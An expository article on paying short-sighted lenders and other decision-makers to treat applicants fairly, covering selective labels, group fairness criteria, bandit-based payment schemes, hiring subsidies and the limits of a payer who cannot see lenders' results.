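# Fairness incentives for myopic agents: how repeated classification affects lenders, employers and the people they score

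## The setting: repeated decisions, and who in them is short-sighted

Fairness incentives for myopic agents are payments or other inducements that lead short-sighted people to treat others fairly. A myopic agent picks whatever looks best in the current round and ignores later rounds. The subject lies between computer science and economics, and its standard example is a lender. Every week some people apply for a loan. The lender has money for only a few of them, so it uses what it knows about each to choose those it expects to bring the best return today. Later it finds out who repaid and uses that in its next decisions.

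A lender learns whether applicants repay only if it lends to them, so it never finds out which rejected applicants would have repaid. It may not learn from other lenders' loans either. *Escaping the Subprime Trap in Algorithmic Lending* (2025) models two banks, and a bank that rejects an applicant, or loses the applicant to a cheaper offer, never observes the repayment. Researchers call outcomes that are observed only after certain decisions selective labels. They also occur outside lending, for instance when a judge deciding on bail learns whether a defendant reoffends before trial only if the defendant goes free.

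A short-sighted lender that sees outcomes only for the people it funds can permanently shut out a good borrower after one chance default, even without prejudice. Suppose that the same two people apply every week, that each would repay four times in five, and that the lender can fund only one of them. It has lent to each once before. There is a 32 per cent chance that one repaid and the other defaulted. If the lender scores a repayment as 1 and a default as 0, the person who repaid then has an average of 1 and the other has an average of 0. Later defaults can lower the first average but never to 0, so the lender never funds the second person again and never discovers that the two were equally likely to repay.

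### Scores, thresholds and errors

Most lenders use a score rather than a running average for each person. A score, such as the American FICO credit score, is a single number that summarises what the lender knows about an applicant, with higher values for people who seem more likely to repay. The lender sets a threshold and accepts everyone above it. A rule that turns the available information into a yes or a no is called a classifier, and a score with a threshold is the most common kind.

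The same terms apply to employers, colleges, hosts and courts. The decision-maker is whoever accepts or rejects, and the applicant is the person with the score. An applicant is qualified if accepting them would turn out well, for example if a borrower would repay or a student would pass. The decision-maker cares about qualification but cannot see it in advance.

Here are invented figures for two groups of 100 applicants each.

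| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 50 | 20 |
| Qualified and accepted | 40 | 16 |
| Unqualified applicants | 50 | 80 |
| Unqualified and accepted | 10 | 16 |
| All accepted | 50 | 32 |

The qualification rate, the share of a group that is qualified, is 50 per cent in group A and 20 per cent in group B. The true positive rate, the share of qualified applicants whom the rule accepts, is 80 per cent in both groups (40 out of 50 in A and 16 out of 20 in B). The false positive rate, the share of unqualified applicants whom the rule accepts, is 20 per cent in both (10 out of 50 in A and 16 out of 80 in B). Lowering the threshold can raise the true and false positive rates but cannot reduce them, because it only adds to the applicants accepted. A lender that wants to accept more good borrowers using the same score therefore usually has to accept more bad ones too.

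The rule also changes over time. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) describe the cycle in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*. The decision-maker publishes a rule, and the population responds, which may change both applicants' features and their outcomes. The decision-maker sees every applicant's features, computes their scores, accepts those who reach the threshold, and observes outcomes only for those accepted. It then fits a new rule to the latest data.

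This can go wrong even when the population does not respond. In their example, every applicant would repay, but nine in ten have a low value on the one feature the lender looks at, and the rest have a high value. If the lender knew everyone's outcome, the best rule in the very simple family they consider would give the feature no weight. But a lender that starts with some positive weight accepts only the high-value applicants and sees all of them repay. When it refits the rule to those loans, it raises the weight as far as the model allows. The data appear to support the rule, even though it denies loans to the low-value applicants, who would also have repaid.

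### Three tests of fairness between groups

Is the rule in the table fair to group B? That depends on which numbers one compares.

Demographic parity requires the same acceptance rate in every group. The decisions in the table fail this test, accepting 50 per cent of group A and 32 per cent of group B. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, raise two objections to the criterion. A decision-maker could satisfy it by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the percentages match. And if the groups differ in the share of people who would repay, it forbids even a rule that accepts exactly those people. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers demographic parity well suited to hiring and admissions, where law or policy may call for proportional numbers, but hard to justify for predictions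 of crime.

Equal error rates means that every group has the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate. The table meets this criterion, and a perfect rule always does. Hardt and his co-authors proposed it under the name equalized odds, and Chouldechova calls it error rate balance. The idea is that two equally qualified people should face the same odds whichever group they come from. A weaker version, equal opportunity, compares only the true positive rates, so it protects only the people who would have repaid.

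Predictive parity requires that a positive decision be equally likely to be correct in every group. The decisions in the table fall well short of this, since 40 of the 50 loans to group A go to people who will repay, but only 16 of the 32 loans to group B do. The lender could fix this by raising the threshold for group B. If it then accepted 15 people from group B, 12 of them qualified, the success rate there would match group A's 80 per cent. But only 12 of the 20 qualified people in group B would then get a loan, a true positive rate of 60 per cent, and a qualified borrower would have a better chance of getting a loan in group A.

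Chouldechova proved that a classifier cannot satisfy both predictive parity and equal error rates unless it is perfect or the groups have equal qualification rates. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) restates this result.

Demographic parity also conflicts with the other two. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) showed in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that if qualified people have the same average score in both groups, and the same holds for unqualified people, the groups' overall averages must still differ when their shares of qualified people differ. The same thing happens in the table, where identical error rates produce 50 acceptances in one group and 32 in the other.

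This conflict lay behind a public dispute over COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. A "positive" here counts against the defendant. Journalists at ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk label. Northpointe, the company behind the score, replied that a high-risk label was about equally accurate for both groups. Chouldechova re-examined the records of 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and found that both sides had the facts right. The recorded reoffending rates were 51 per cent for black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants, and when rates differ that much, a score that satisfies predictive parity must have unequal error rates.

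The theorem takes the qualification rates as given, though, which means assuming that the rule sorts people without changing their behavior. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, identify this as the key assumption behind the impossibility results. It is reasonable for a medical diagnosis or a past conviction, but much less so for a degree or a habit of paying bills on time, which people can acquire because a rule rewards it.

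Selective labels also make some fairness criteria harder to check than others. A lender can check demographic parity by counting applications and acceptances, and it can check predictive parity using the outcomes of accepted applicants, which it has. Equal error rates are harder to check because the true positive rate is a share of all qualified applicants, including those the lender rejected. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, show that the groups always look equal when this rate is computed from accepted applicants alone. A sample with no rejected applicants gives a true positive rate of 100 per cent whatever the rule, so a lender could report equal error rates in good faith and be wrong. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research on credit algorithms in which tests on approved applicants systematically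 misrepresented both accuracy and fairness for the full pool of applicants.

### Who the myopic agents are

*Fairness Incentives for Myopic Agents* (Kannan, Kearns and colleagues, 2017) uses "myopic agents" to mean the people who do the choosing. Its examples are lenders on Prosper, a website through which individuals lend to one another, and hosts on Airbnb. An occasional user of such a site cares about the current loan or guest, and has no reason to take a chance on an unfamiliar applicant so that later lenders or hosts can learn from the result. Because these decision-makers all reason alike, the model treats them as a single agent who picks the applicant with the highest estimated reward in every round.

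The applicants in this model don't try to improve their chances, for example by going back to college after a rejection or paying off a credit card. In the simpler version, the same individuals are considered every round, and the true average reward from each of them never changes. In the richer version, each option is a group, represented each round by a new member with new features, but the relation between features and expected reward stays fixed within the group.

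A third party, the principal, wants the choices to be fair but cannot make them itself. The principal is the platform or a regulator, and it can only offer the decision-maker a payment for choosing a given applicant. It wants meritocratic fairness between individuals rather than any of the three group criteria. Under meritocratic fairness, no applicant may have a better chance of being chosen than another whose true expected reward is at least as high.

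Kannan, Kearns and their co-authors mention two reasons a platform might pay for that. The first is bad publicity, which Airbnb faced after a field study found racial discrimination by its hosts. They note that hosts who had never had a minority guest were more likely to discriminate, which fits the idea that short-sightedness plays some part. The second is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the American law against discrimination in lending, which requires lenders to give reasons when they turn someone down. On Prosper that duty falls on the platform, which has to account for the combined decisions of many separate lenders.

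The legal background has changed since 2017. In April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published a rule removing the "effects test" from Regulation B, which implements the Act, according to *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a summary by the American law firm Cooley. The test covered disparate impact, meaning lending policies that look neutral but fall harder on some groups. The rule took effect on July 21. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers challenged it in federal court in October, Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, written for the National Consumer Law Center, which represents them. None of the main changes Cooley lists concerns the duty to give reasons.

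In a second family of models, merit can change. In *The Disparate Equilibria of Algorithmic Decision Making when Individuals Invest Rationally* (Liu, Wilson and colleagues, 2019), each round brings a new batch of applicants, who look at the current rule and become qualified if the better chance of acceptance is worth the investment. The decision-maker then refits the rule to the resulting population and applies it to the next batch. If a rule often rejects qualified people in one group, fewer members of that group will become qualified, and the refitted rule may then be even worse for that group. Neither side plans ahead. Applicants respond to the current rule, and the decision-maker responds to the latest qualification rates without considering how its next rule will change them.

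These papers use "agent" and "myopic" inconsistently. When Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, apply their framework to classification, the "agent" is the person being classified and the "principal" is whoever sets the rule, so the lender, an agent in the 2017 model, becomes the principal. In *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (2026), the short-sighted ("greedy") agents are also on the applicants' side. Zhang, Tu and colleagues (2020), in *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?*, apply "myopic" to the institution, a bank that maximises its immediate return, but unlike the 2017 model, they let applicants' qualifications change after every decision.

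*Downstream Effects of Affirmative Action* (Kannan, Roth and Ziani, 2018), which shares two authors with the 2017 paper, describes that paper as a study of how a regulator can give a lender financial incentives to satisfy fairness constraints. This confirms that the short-sighted party is the lender, who receives the incentives.

If applicants' merits are fixed, the harm lies in the choices themselves, and a principal with enough money can correct them round by round. If applicants respond to those choices, one that is fair this week can change who is qualified next year, and not always for the better. Zhang and her co-authors point out that an accepted applicant may gain resources that help them stay qualified, or may stop trying. According to *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026), a central finding of research on long-run fairness is that a constraint imposed at every round can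 fail over the whole period, or even harm the disadvantaged group. We therefore need to know how much it costs to make short-sighted decision-makers choose fairly, and whether requiring them to follow a fairness rule gives applicants more or less reason to become qualified.

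## Paying short-sighted lenders when the payer sees their records

Computer scientists treat choices like the lender's as bandit problems, after the "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine. A gambler faces several machines with unknown average payouts and learns about a machine only by playing it. Kannan and colleagues model lending this way, with k options, called arms, and T rounds. In each round the lender picks one arm and receives a random reward between 0 and 1, without knowing any arm's average reward. Allowing only one arm per round represents limited resources, such as money for a single loan or one spare room on a given night.

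In the classic case, the simpler version of the model, each arm is a person who applies in every round. The lender estimates a person's worth as the average of the rewards that person has brought so far, and the model starts with at least one past loan to everyone so that this average exists. Before each round, the principal can offer the lender a payment for picking any of the applicants, and pays only for the one picked. The lender adds each applicant's payment to their average and picks the highest sum, so someone with an average of 0.62 and a payment of 0.10 beats someone with an average of 0.70 and no payment. If two sums tie, the lender picks the applicant with the larger payment.

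In the richer version, the linear contextual case, each arm is a group. The lender sees d features of the group's current applicant, such as income and existing debts, which together are called the context. The applicant's expected reward is a weighted sum of these features, with separate weights for each group. *Fairness in Learning* (Joseph, Kearns and colleagues, 2016), the source of the 2017 model's idea of fairness, justifies separate weights with the example of a college that might give test scores less weight in a wealthy population that hires tutors than in a working-class one that doesn't. The lender estimates each group's weights by regression on the members it has funded, and the principal knows the lender's regression method.

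The principal here has full information, meaning it sees everything the lender sees, including the reward from every past loan. A platform that handles repayments could be in this position. A regulator that sees only who received loans is in a much worse position, and the next section covers that case.

### What counts as a fair round

Take any two applicants i and j in some round. Write πᵢ for the probability that the lender picks i, given everything that has happened so far, and μᵢ for i's true expected reward. The round is fair if, for every such pair,

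πᵢ > πⱼ only if μᵢ > μⱼ.

A strictly better chance therefore requires a strictly higher true expected reward. A payment scheme is fair if, with probability at least 1 − δ, every round is fair, where δ is a small chance of failure chosen by the principal, say 5 per cent. The abstract of the 2017 paper reverses the fairness condition, with "more qualified individuals" never preferred over less qualified ones. The formal definition, which the proofs use, forbids preferring less qualified individuals over more qualified ones.

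The condition requires the lender to give equally good applicants an equal chance, but not to favor better ones. A lottery among all applicants therefore always meets the condition, however much they differ. Always picking the best applicant, with ties broken at random, also meets it, and is what a profit-seeking lender with perfect knowledge would do. Fairness and profit conflict only while the lender is still learning which applicants are good.

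A short-sighted lender breaks the rule easily. In the earlier example of two equally reliable borrowers, one ended up with every loan and the other with none. A better borrower can lose out in the same way. Suppose Ana would repay nine times in ten and Ben six times in ten, and each has had one loan. There is a 6 per cent chance (0.1 × 0.6) that Ana defaulted and Ben repaid. If that happens, the lender funds Ben for ever. Each of those rounds is unfair to Ana and lowers the lender's expected reward by 0.3. This unlucky start alone gives an expected loss of 0.018 per round, so regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

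*Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) derives severe learning failures for a wide range of myopic behavior, including various biases in how people read past results. It extends these findings to agents who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, which suggests that the failures don't come only from relying on crude averages.

The definition allows a lender to favor one group over another even when their prospects differ for historical reasons. Suppose that members of group B repay 10 percentage points less often than members of group A with identical files, because past exclusion from home ownership left their families with less to fall back on in a bad month. The lender has no data on family wealth. If one person from each group applies with the same file, the expected rewards might be 0.80 for the member of group A and 0.70 for the member of group B, and the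 lender may then choose the member of group A every time. Kannan and his co-authors acknowledge that their notion does not address inequities "outside the model", and they call it aligned with "(apparent) meritocracy".

The definition does give group B some protection. Joseph and his co-authors stress that it applies person by person. A group that is less creditworthy on average may end up with fewer loans, but the lender may not favor an applicant from the other group over a member of this group who is at least as creditworthy. In the contextual case, though, the definition treats a person as a file with a group label. A member of group B who would certainly repay, but whose file looks like everyone else's, counts as a 0.70. The lender can hold the group's record against that applicant without breaking the rule, and more lending won't correct this, because 0.70 is the true average for people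 with that file. *Fair Algorithms for Infinite and Contextual Bandits* (2016) points out that meritocratic fairness can be defined without groups, and that an algorithm can satisfy even its strictest form without knowing which group each person belongs to. But no version of meritocratic fairness gives the lender information that is missing from the file.

### How the payments work

The principal doesn't know the true means either, so it puts a confidence interval around each applicant's average. The intervals are wide enough that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every interval contains its applicant's true mean in every round. For an applicant who has had n loans before round t, the interval extends √( ln(π²(t+1)²/3δ) / 2n ) to either side of the average, where π is the constant 3.14. As an applicant gets more loans, the interval narrows roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

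Suppose that Carla, David and Emil have averages of 0.70, 0.62 and 0.40, and that each interval reaches 0.05 to either side.

| | Average | Interval | Chance of the loan | Payment if drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 0.70 | 0.65 to 0.75 | 1/2 | 0 |
| David | 0.62 | 0.57 to 0.67 | 1/2 | 0.08 |
| Emil | 0.40 | 0.35 to 0.45 | 0 | none |

Carla's and David's intervals overlap between 0.65 and 0.67, so both might have a true mean of 0.66, or David might be the better borrower. As long as that is possible, they must have equal chances of being chosen. Emil's interval lies wholly below theirs, so the lender may pass him over. The principal therefore tosses a fair coin between Carla and David. If the coin picks Carla, the principal offers nothing, since the lender would choose her anyway. If it picks David, the principal offers the lender 0.08 to choose him, which is the gap between the two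 averages. This raises David's total value to the lender to 0.70, the same as Carla's, and the lender breaks the tie in favor of the borrower with the payment. The expected payment in this round is 0.04. The lender loses nothing by its own estimate, because it expects 0.70 in reward and payment combined either way.

Two applicants must have the same chance if a chain of overlapping intervals connects them, even if their own intervals don't overlap. Suppose Farah also applies, with an average of 0.54 and an interval from 0.49 to 0.59. Her interval doesn't reach Carla's, so the principal can be confident that Carla is the better borrower. But it overlaps David's, and he and Farah might both have a true mean of 0.58. Farah must therefore have the same chance as David, who must have the same chance as Carla. Each of the three gets one chance in three, and the payments for choosing Carla, David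 and Farah are 0, 0.08 and 0.16. The expected payment doubles to 0.08.

Joseph and his co-authors call two applicants linked if their intervals overlap, and chained if a series of links connects them. In every round, the principal finds the chain that includes the applicant whose interval has the highest upper end. It picks one applicant from that chain at random and offers a payment for choosing them, equal to the gap between their average and the highest average. It offers nothing for choosing anyone else.

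With probability at least 1 − δ, the intervals contain the true means in all rounds at once, and every round is then fair. The intervals in the top chain overlap to cover an unbroken stretch that reaches the highest upper end of all. An applicant outside the chain has an interval that overlaps none of them, so it must lie wholly below the stretch. That applicant's true mean is therefore lower than the true mean of everyone in the chain, so it is fair for members of the chain to have a better chance. Everyone in the chain has the same chance, which is fair whatever their true means are. Applicants outside it all have a chance of zero, so none of them is favoured over another.

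The scheme works only if the payment is right. If the principal misjudged the gap and offered 0.07 for David, the lender would choose Carla, and David would lose his half chance of the loan. The principal therefore needs full information, so that it knows the lender's averages exactly.

The payer must also know how much the lender values money. In the model, a unit of payment is worth as much to every lender as a unit of reward. In *Incentivizing Exploration with Heterogeneous Value of Money*, Han, Kempe and Qiang (2015) study agents who value money differently. Their example is a professional photographer who will accept a worse camera only for a much bigger discount than an amateur would want. A lender who valued money at half the standard rate would need 0.16 to choose David, and one who didn't value extra money at all would never choose him. A payment equal to the gap in averages would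 also be too small for a prejudiced lender. Kannan and his co-authors cite evidence of discrimination among Prosper's lenders, but the lender in their model is short of data, not prejudiced.

### What fairness costs

The worst-case cost follows from the length of the chain. If two intervals overlap, their averages differ by at most one interval width. The highest and lowest averages in a chain of k people therefore differ by at most about k widths, and no payment exceeds that. After t rounds, a person who has been in the chain throughout has had about t/k loans, so the width is around √(k/t), ignoring logarithms. The largest payment in round t is therefore around k × √(k/t), or √(k³/t). Summing over T rounds gives a total of order √(k³T).

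Quadrupling the number of rounds therefore roughly doubles the total cost and halves the average payment per round. Doubling the number of applicants raises the bound by a factor of about 2.8. If Carla and David are equally good, their intervals will overlap forever, and the principal will keep paying smaller and smaller amounts to keep their chances equal.

These are worst-case bounds, and they become useful only after many rounds. No payment needs to exceed 1, because rewards lie between 0 and 1. With three applicants and δ at 5 per cent, the bound of k widths drops below 1 only after about 970 rounds, even if the loans are spread evenly. By round 14,000, the example's intervals of 0.05 to either side would each require around 4,650 loans to one person. Nobody takes out thousands of loans on a lending website, so the classic case makes more sense if an arm is a type of applicant. Joseph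 and his co-authors suggest such a reading, in which a loan officer has sorted applicants into k classes and cannot tell the members of a class apart.

The theorem's full bound includes an extra term, δT, to allow for the chance that the intervals fail. With δ fixed at 5 per cent, that term grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so a principal who wants the expected cost to grow more slowly must pick a smaller δ for a longer run. Joseph and his co-authors assume a δ below 1/√T. Choosing a smaller δ adds little to the cost, since the interval widths depend on δ only through a logarithm.

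The cost proof also assumes that a person who drops out of the top chain never returns. The fair algorithm in *Fairness in Learning* ensures this by removing such people permanently, but the payment algorithm, as printed by Kannan and his co-authors, recomputes the chain from all the applicants in every round. Someone who returned after a long absence would have few loans and a wide confidence interval, and might require a large payment, so the principal should remove people permanently too. This rule is reasonable only because merits never change in the model, and it would be harsh on a borrower who had since found a better job.

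In the contextual case, the bound is d times as large, again ignoring logarithmic factors. The width of the interval now depends on the applicant's features as well as on the number of past loans to the group. If an applicant resembles group members whom the lender has already funded, the prediction is fairly precise. An unusual applicant has a wide interval, which is more likely to join the top chain. The guarantee holds for any sequence of applicants, even one chosen by an adversary.

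Much depends on the assumption that expected reward is a weighted sum of features. Joseph and his co-authors link fair learning to a model called KWIK, for "Knows What It Knows", in which a learner must either predict accurately or admit that it doesn't know. If a learner can do this with few such admissions, fair learning is also fast, as it is with weighted sums. But suppose applicants repay only if they meet every condition on some unknown list, such as having a degree, a clean driving record and no earlier default. Then a fair learner can lose substantially in every round for a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the number of features, whereas a learner without the fairness constraint doesn't have this problem.

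### Regret, and the price of not favoring anyone too soon

The payments also solve the lender's own learning problem. Everyone in the top chain has a true mean within about k widths of the best, so the expected loss of reward in a round has the same bound as the payment, and total regret is also of order √(k³T). Every loan to David narrows his interval, and eventually the principal can tell whether he belongs in the chain. Without the payments, the lender might never have found out. Kannan and his co-authors treat the low regret as a side effect, since their principal wants fairness and has no direct interest in the lender's earnings. Fairness alone doesn't guarantee low regret, because a lottery among all applicants in every round is perfectly fair but loses a constant amount per round whenever their true means differ.

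For regret, no fair learner can avoid the factor of k³. Joseph and his co-authors prove that on some problems, any fair learner loses a constant amount per round for on the order of k³ rounds. In their example, the true means of k applicants lie on levels spaced 1/(3k) apart, from about one third to about two thirds. Each applicant's mean is one of two adjacent levels, with equal probability, so neighboring applicants have a one in four chance of being exactly equal. A fair learner must treat neighbors alike until it can rule that out, which takes on the order of k² observations per applicant. Until then, every applicant must be treated like the next, so the learner must choose at random among all k, and no applicant collects k² observations until about k³ rounds have passed. Throughout that time, the average reward is near one half, while the best applicant would bring at least two thirds.

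The same ladder makes payments expensive. A short-sighted lender won't accept someone with a lower average unless the payment covers the gap, so a principal who needs the lender to choose randomly among everyone on the ladder must pay around one sixth per round while the random choice lasts.

Standard learning methods avoid the problem by being unfair. The best known is the upper confidence bound (UCB) rule, which picks the applicant whose interval has the highest upper end. Suppose Carla's interval is 0.70 plus or minus 0.05, while David has had fewer loans and his is 0.62 plus or minus 0.15. The UCB rule picks David with certainty, since 0.77 is higher than 0.75, even though Carla may well be the better borrower. Meritocratic fairness doesn't allow a lender to favor David because his estimate is less certain, since Carla may deserve the loan more. But UCB learns faster than a fair learner,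 because its regret guarantee becomes meaningful after on the order of k rounds rather than k³.

### Paying for exploration alone

The idea of paying myopic people to try unfamiliar options predates its use for fairness. In *Incentivizing exploration*, Frazier, Kempe and colleagues (2014) consider a principal who wants the highest total reward over time, but selfish, myopic individuals make the choices. For instance, a funding agency might pay scientists to take on risky projects. Han and his co-authors, who extend this model, add the example of an online shop that discounts products with few reviews so that later customers can learn whether those products are good.

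In this model, a reward one round later counts for a fraction γ of its value today. Let OPT be the total that the principal could expect if it made all the choices itself. Frazier and his co-authors show that the principal can secure a share ρ of OPT, using payments worth at most a share b of OPT, whenever √b + √(1 − ρ) > √γ. With γ at 0.9, a principal who pays nothing can be sure of just under 10 per cent of OPT. Payments worth about 6 per cent of OPT are enough to guarantee half of it, and payments worth a little over 40 per cent guarantee nine tenths. To do this, the principal leaves the individuals to their own choice with some fixed probability in each round, and otherwise pays them to do what a far-sighted planner would.

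This arrangement does not protect applicants. If an option offers no prospect of long-term gain, the principal has no reason to pay anyone to try it, even if it is exactly as good as the one people are choosing. For example, a principal who knows one good borrower well can leave an equally good one permanently without a loan. Meritocratic fairness, by contrast, requires the principal to keep paying for equal treatment.

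In *Incentivized Exploration for Multi-Armed Bandits under Reward Drift* (2019), which studies payments for exploration without a fairness requirement, both regret and total payments grow only with the logarithm of T, even though payments distort the feedback (a customer with a discount might write a kinder review). Going from 1,000 rounds to 4,000 raises a logarithm by about a fifth, while it doubles a square root. The two bounds aren't directly comparable, however, because logarithmic bounds of this kind rely on a definite gap between the best option and the runner-up, and the √(k³T) bound doesn't. Joseph and his co-authors note that they could also state a logarithmic bound if there were such gaps, and that without them even an unconstrained learner must suffer regret of order √(kT). Under the same assumptions, fairness therefore multiplies the regret bound by about k, or tenfold for ten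 applicants, and leaves its growth over time unchanged.

Other work on paid exploration relaxes the assumption of a fixed, short list of options. In *Incentivized Exploration of Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits* (2024), rewards change over time, as a borrower's reliability might. In *Incentivized Lipschitz Bandits*, Chakraborty, Rege and colleagues (2025) allow infinitely many options, with similar options bringing similar rewards. If the options vary along a single dimension, their bounds on regret and payments grow as the two-thirds power of T, so quadrupling the number of rounds multiplies the bounds by about 2.5. Both papers aim to keep regret and payments low, but neither result carries over automatically to a principal who must also keep every round fair.

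*How to incentivize self-interested agents to explore when they prefer to exploit?* (2024) covers research on getting myopic people to explore without paying them. A platform collects users' experiences and influences later users by choosing what to tell them. For example, a website might recommend a little-known hotel without revealing how few guests have stayed there. This requires the platform to know more than its users. In the full-information model of lending, the principal and the lender know the same things, so the principal has to pay.

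### Hiring subsidies that come to an end

Komiyama and Noda (2020), in *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning*, apply paid exploration to discrimination between groups. Myopic firms take turns hiring one worker each and share the results. Each firm uses regression to predict candidates' skill from their characteristics, with separate estimates for a majority and a minority group. The groups are in fact identical, and no firm is prejudiced.

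If one candidate from each group applies in every round, firms that underrate the minority correct their mistake. The majority candidate is sometimes weak enough that the minority candidate gets the job, and the firms learn from the result. With more majority candidates, all of them are rarely weak at once. Komiyama and Noda prove, for candidates with one characteristic, that if a single minority candidate competes with more than log₂ N majority candidates, where N is the number of firms, there is a substantial chance that no firm ever hires from the minority after the initial trial period. For 1,000 firms, ten majority candidates are enough.

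Komiyama and Noda's first remedy is a subsidy equal to the difference between the upper end of a candidate's confidence interval and the firm's estimate. It leads firms to follow the UCB rule, and the total subsidy grows as √N, up to logarithmic factors. In the earlier example, where David's interval was 0.62 plus or minus 0.15, a firm would receive 0.15 for hiring him, although 0.08 would close the gap with Carla. The subsidy is simple to administer because its size doesn't depend on who the rejected candidates are. But it fails meritocratic fairness in single rounds, for the same reason UCB does. Komiyama and Noda require only that firms make fair and efficient decisions in the long run.

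With that weaker aim, the subsidy can end. Their hybrid scheme pays the same amounts at first, but stops paying for members of a group once uncertainty about them falls below a threshold. By then firms know enough about the minority that ordinary variation among candidates keeps them learning. The total subsidy hardly grows with the number of firms, while regret remains of order √N. In simulations with ten majority and two minority candidates per round and 1,000 firms, the hybrid scheme needed a much smaller budget than the permanent subsidy and had somewhat lower regret.

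A lending platform could not simply copy the hybrid scheme, which depends on new candidates with varied characteristics in every round. In the classic lending model, the same people return with the same merits, so Carla never has a weak round that would give David a chance. The scheme also depends on there being no underlying inequality between the groups. Komiyama and Noda say that fairness and efficiency would often conflict if the groups were unequal. Their subsidy therefore makes up for missing data and would not remove group B's disadvantage in the family wealth example.

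They also examine the Rooney Rule, which needs no subsidy. It began in American football and requires employers to interview at least one minority candidate for each opening. Employers learn something from an interview that is not in the file, and this can win an underrated candidate the job. The drawback of keeping the rule permanently is that, when most candidates come from the majority, the second-best of them often loses an interview to a weaker minority candidate. In the simulations, a rule that lapsed after 100 rounds led to fairer hiring and lower regret.

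## What a payer who cannot see the lenders' results can achieve

The payment needed to persuade a lender to choose David over Carla is the gap between their averages, which only someone who can see the lender's records can calculate. An outside regulator often can't see them, so Kannan and colleagues also study a principal with partial information. This principal knows what payments it has offered and whom the lender chose in each round, but it doesn't see the rewards or, in the contextual case, the applicants' features.

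A regulator that only has counts of loans to each group cannot see the lenders' results. A platform may not see its users' results either, because the reward can depend partly on the person choosing. For example, only an Airbnb host knows how much a quiet guest was worth to them.

A payer who cannot see the lenders' results can still learn about them by making offers. If it offers a lender 0.10 to pick David and the lender picks Carla anyway, Carla's average must be more than 0.10 above David's. But the lender's refusal may itself be unfair to somebody.

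### Why three applicants force a payment of 1 in every round

Suppose merits are fixed, there are at least three applicants, and the principal wants every round to be fair. Kannan and his co-authors prove in Theorem 3.1 that the principal must pay at least 1 in every round. No loan returns more than 1, so the payments add up to at least as much as the lender could earn from lending.

The principal can always get the lender to choose a particular applicant by offering a payment for that applicant at least 1 higher than for anyone else. This works because averages lie between 0 and 1, and the lender takes the larger payment in a tie. But the lender would accept such an offer whatever its records showed, so the principal learns nothing about anyone's merit from the choice, even after many rounds.

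Consider the first round in which the principal offers less, say 0.6 for one of three applicants drawn at random and nothing for the other two. The principal chose this offer without seeing the lenders' results, and the scheme is supposed to be fair for any applicants, so we only need to find three for whom it is unfair. Let Gina return exactly 0.4 on every loan, Hugo 0.39 or 0.41 with equal probability, and Ines exactly 1. Gina and Hugo have the same expected reward, so they must have the same chance of getting a loan. Suppose Hugo has had one loan, which returned 0.39.

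| Applicant drawn | Their average plus the payment | Best rival | The lender picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gina | 1.00 | Ines, 1.00 | Gina |
| Hugo | 0.99 | Ines, 1.00 | Ines |
| Ines | 1.60 | Gina, 0.40 | Ines |

Gina gets the loan one time in three and Hugo never does, although their averages differ by only 0.01. Hugo's average is below 0.4 at least a quarter of the time, however many loans he has had, which is too often for a principal that promised a failure rate δ of 5 per cent. Raising the offer to 0.7 doesn't help, because Gina and Hugo might have expected rewards of 0.3. For every offer below 1, there is a pair of applicants for whom it is only just enough, and the principal can't rule out that these are the applicants it faces.

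The full proof also covers more elaborate schemes, such as random amounts or payments for several applicants at once. Kannan and his co-authors first show that every applicant must be equally likely to have the top payment by any given margin. Otherwise, two equally good applicants who both needed that margin to beat a third would have different chances. They then take the largest margin, c, that the top payment is certain to have over the next one, and set Gina's and Hugo's expected rewards c below Ines's. Gina wins whenever she has the top payment. When Hugo's average is a little low, he needs a margin slightly larger than c, which he sometimes won't get. If c is zero, a similar example works with everyone's expected reward set to one half.

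Real borrowers mostly either repay or default, but the same problem arises. If Gina and Hugo each repay two times in five and Ines always repays, then either Gina or Hugo will often have an average just above 0.4 while the other's is just below. An offer of 0.6 then works for one but not the other.

So the principal has to keep paying 1 and never learns anything. As far as it knows, one applicant returns 1 every time and the others return nothing. It can't tell which one is which, so it has to give everyone an equal chance in every round. With three such applicants, the lender loses two thirds of a unit per round compared with always choosing the best one.

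### Why two applicants are easier

The cheap offer was unfair because Gina and Hugo both had to beat Ines and only one of them could. With two applicants, there is no third person to beat. A lender that turns down a payment to choose one applicant chooses the other, so fairness depends only on whether the other is really better. The principal can make sure of this by offering so much that the lender would refuse only if the other applicant were better.

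In each round, the principal picks one of the two applicants by coin toss and offers to pay the lender for choosing that applicant. The payment equals the sum of two confidence widths, one for each applicant. In round t, the width for an applicant who has had n loans is 2√( ln(π²(t+1)²/3δ) / n ), about 1.4 times the full length of the interval in the full-information scheme. The principal permanently stops paying the first time the lender refuses.

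While the lender accepts the offer, each applicant has a one in two chance of being chosen, which is always fair. If the lender refuses, the gap between the averages must be larger than both estimation errors together could produce, so the applicant it prefers has the higher true mean. The offer is more than twice what this proof needs. The extra amount ensures that a later run of poor results can't push the better applicant's average below the other's, so the lender's unpaid choices stay fair after the principal stops making offers.

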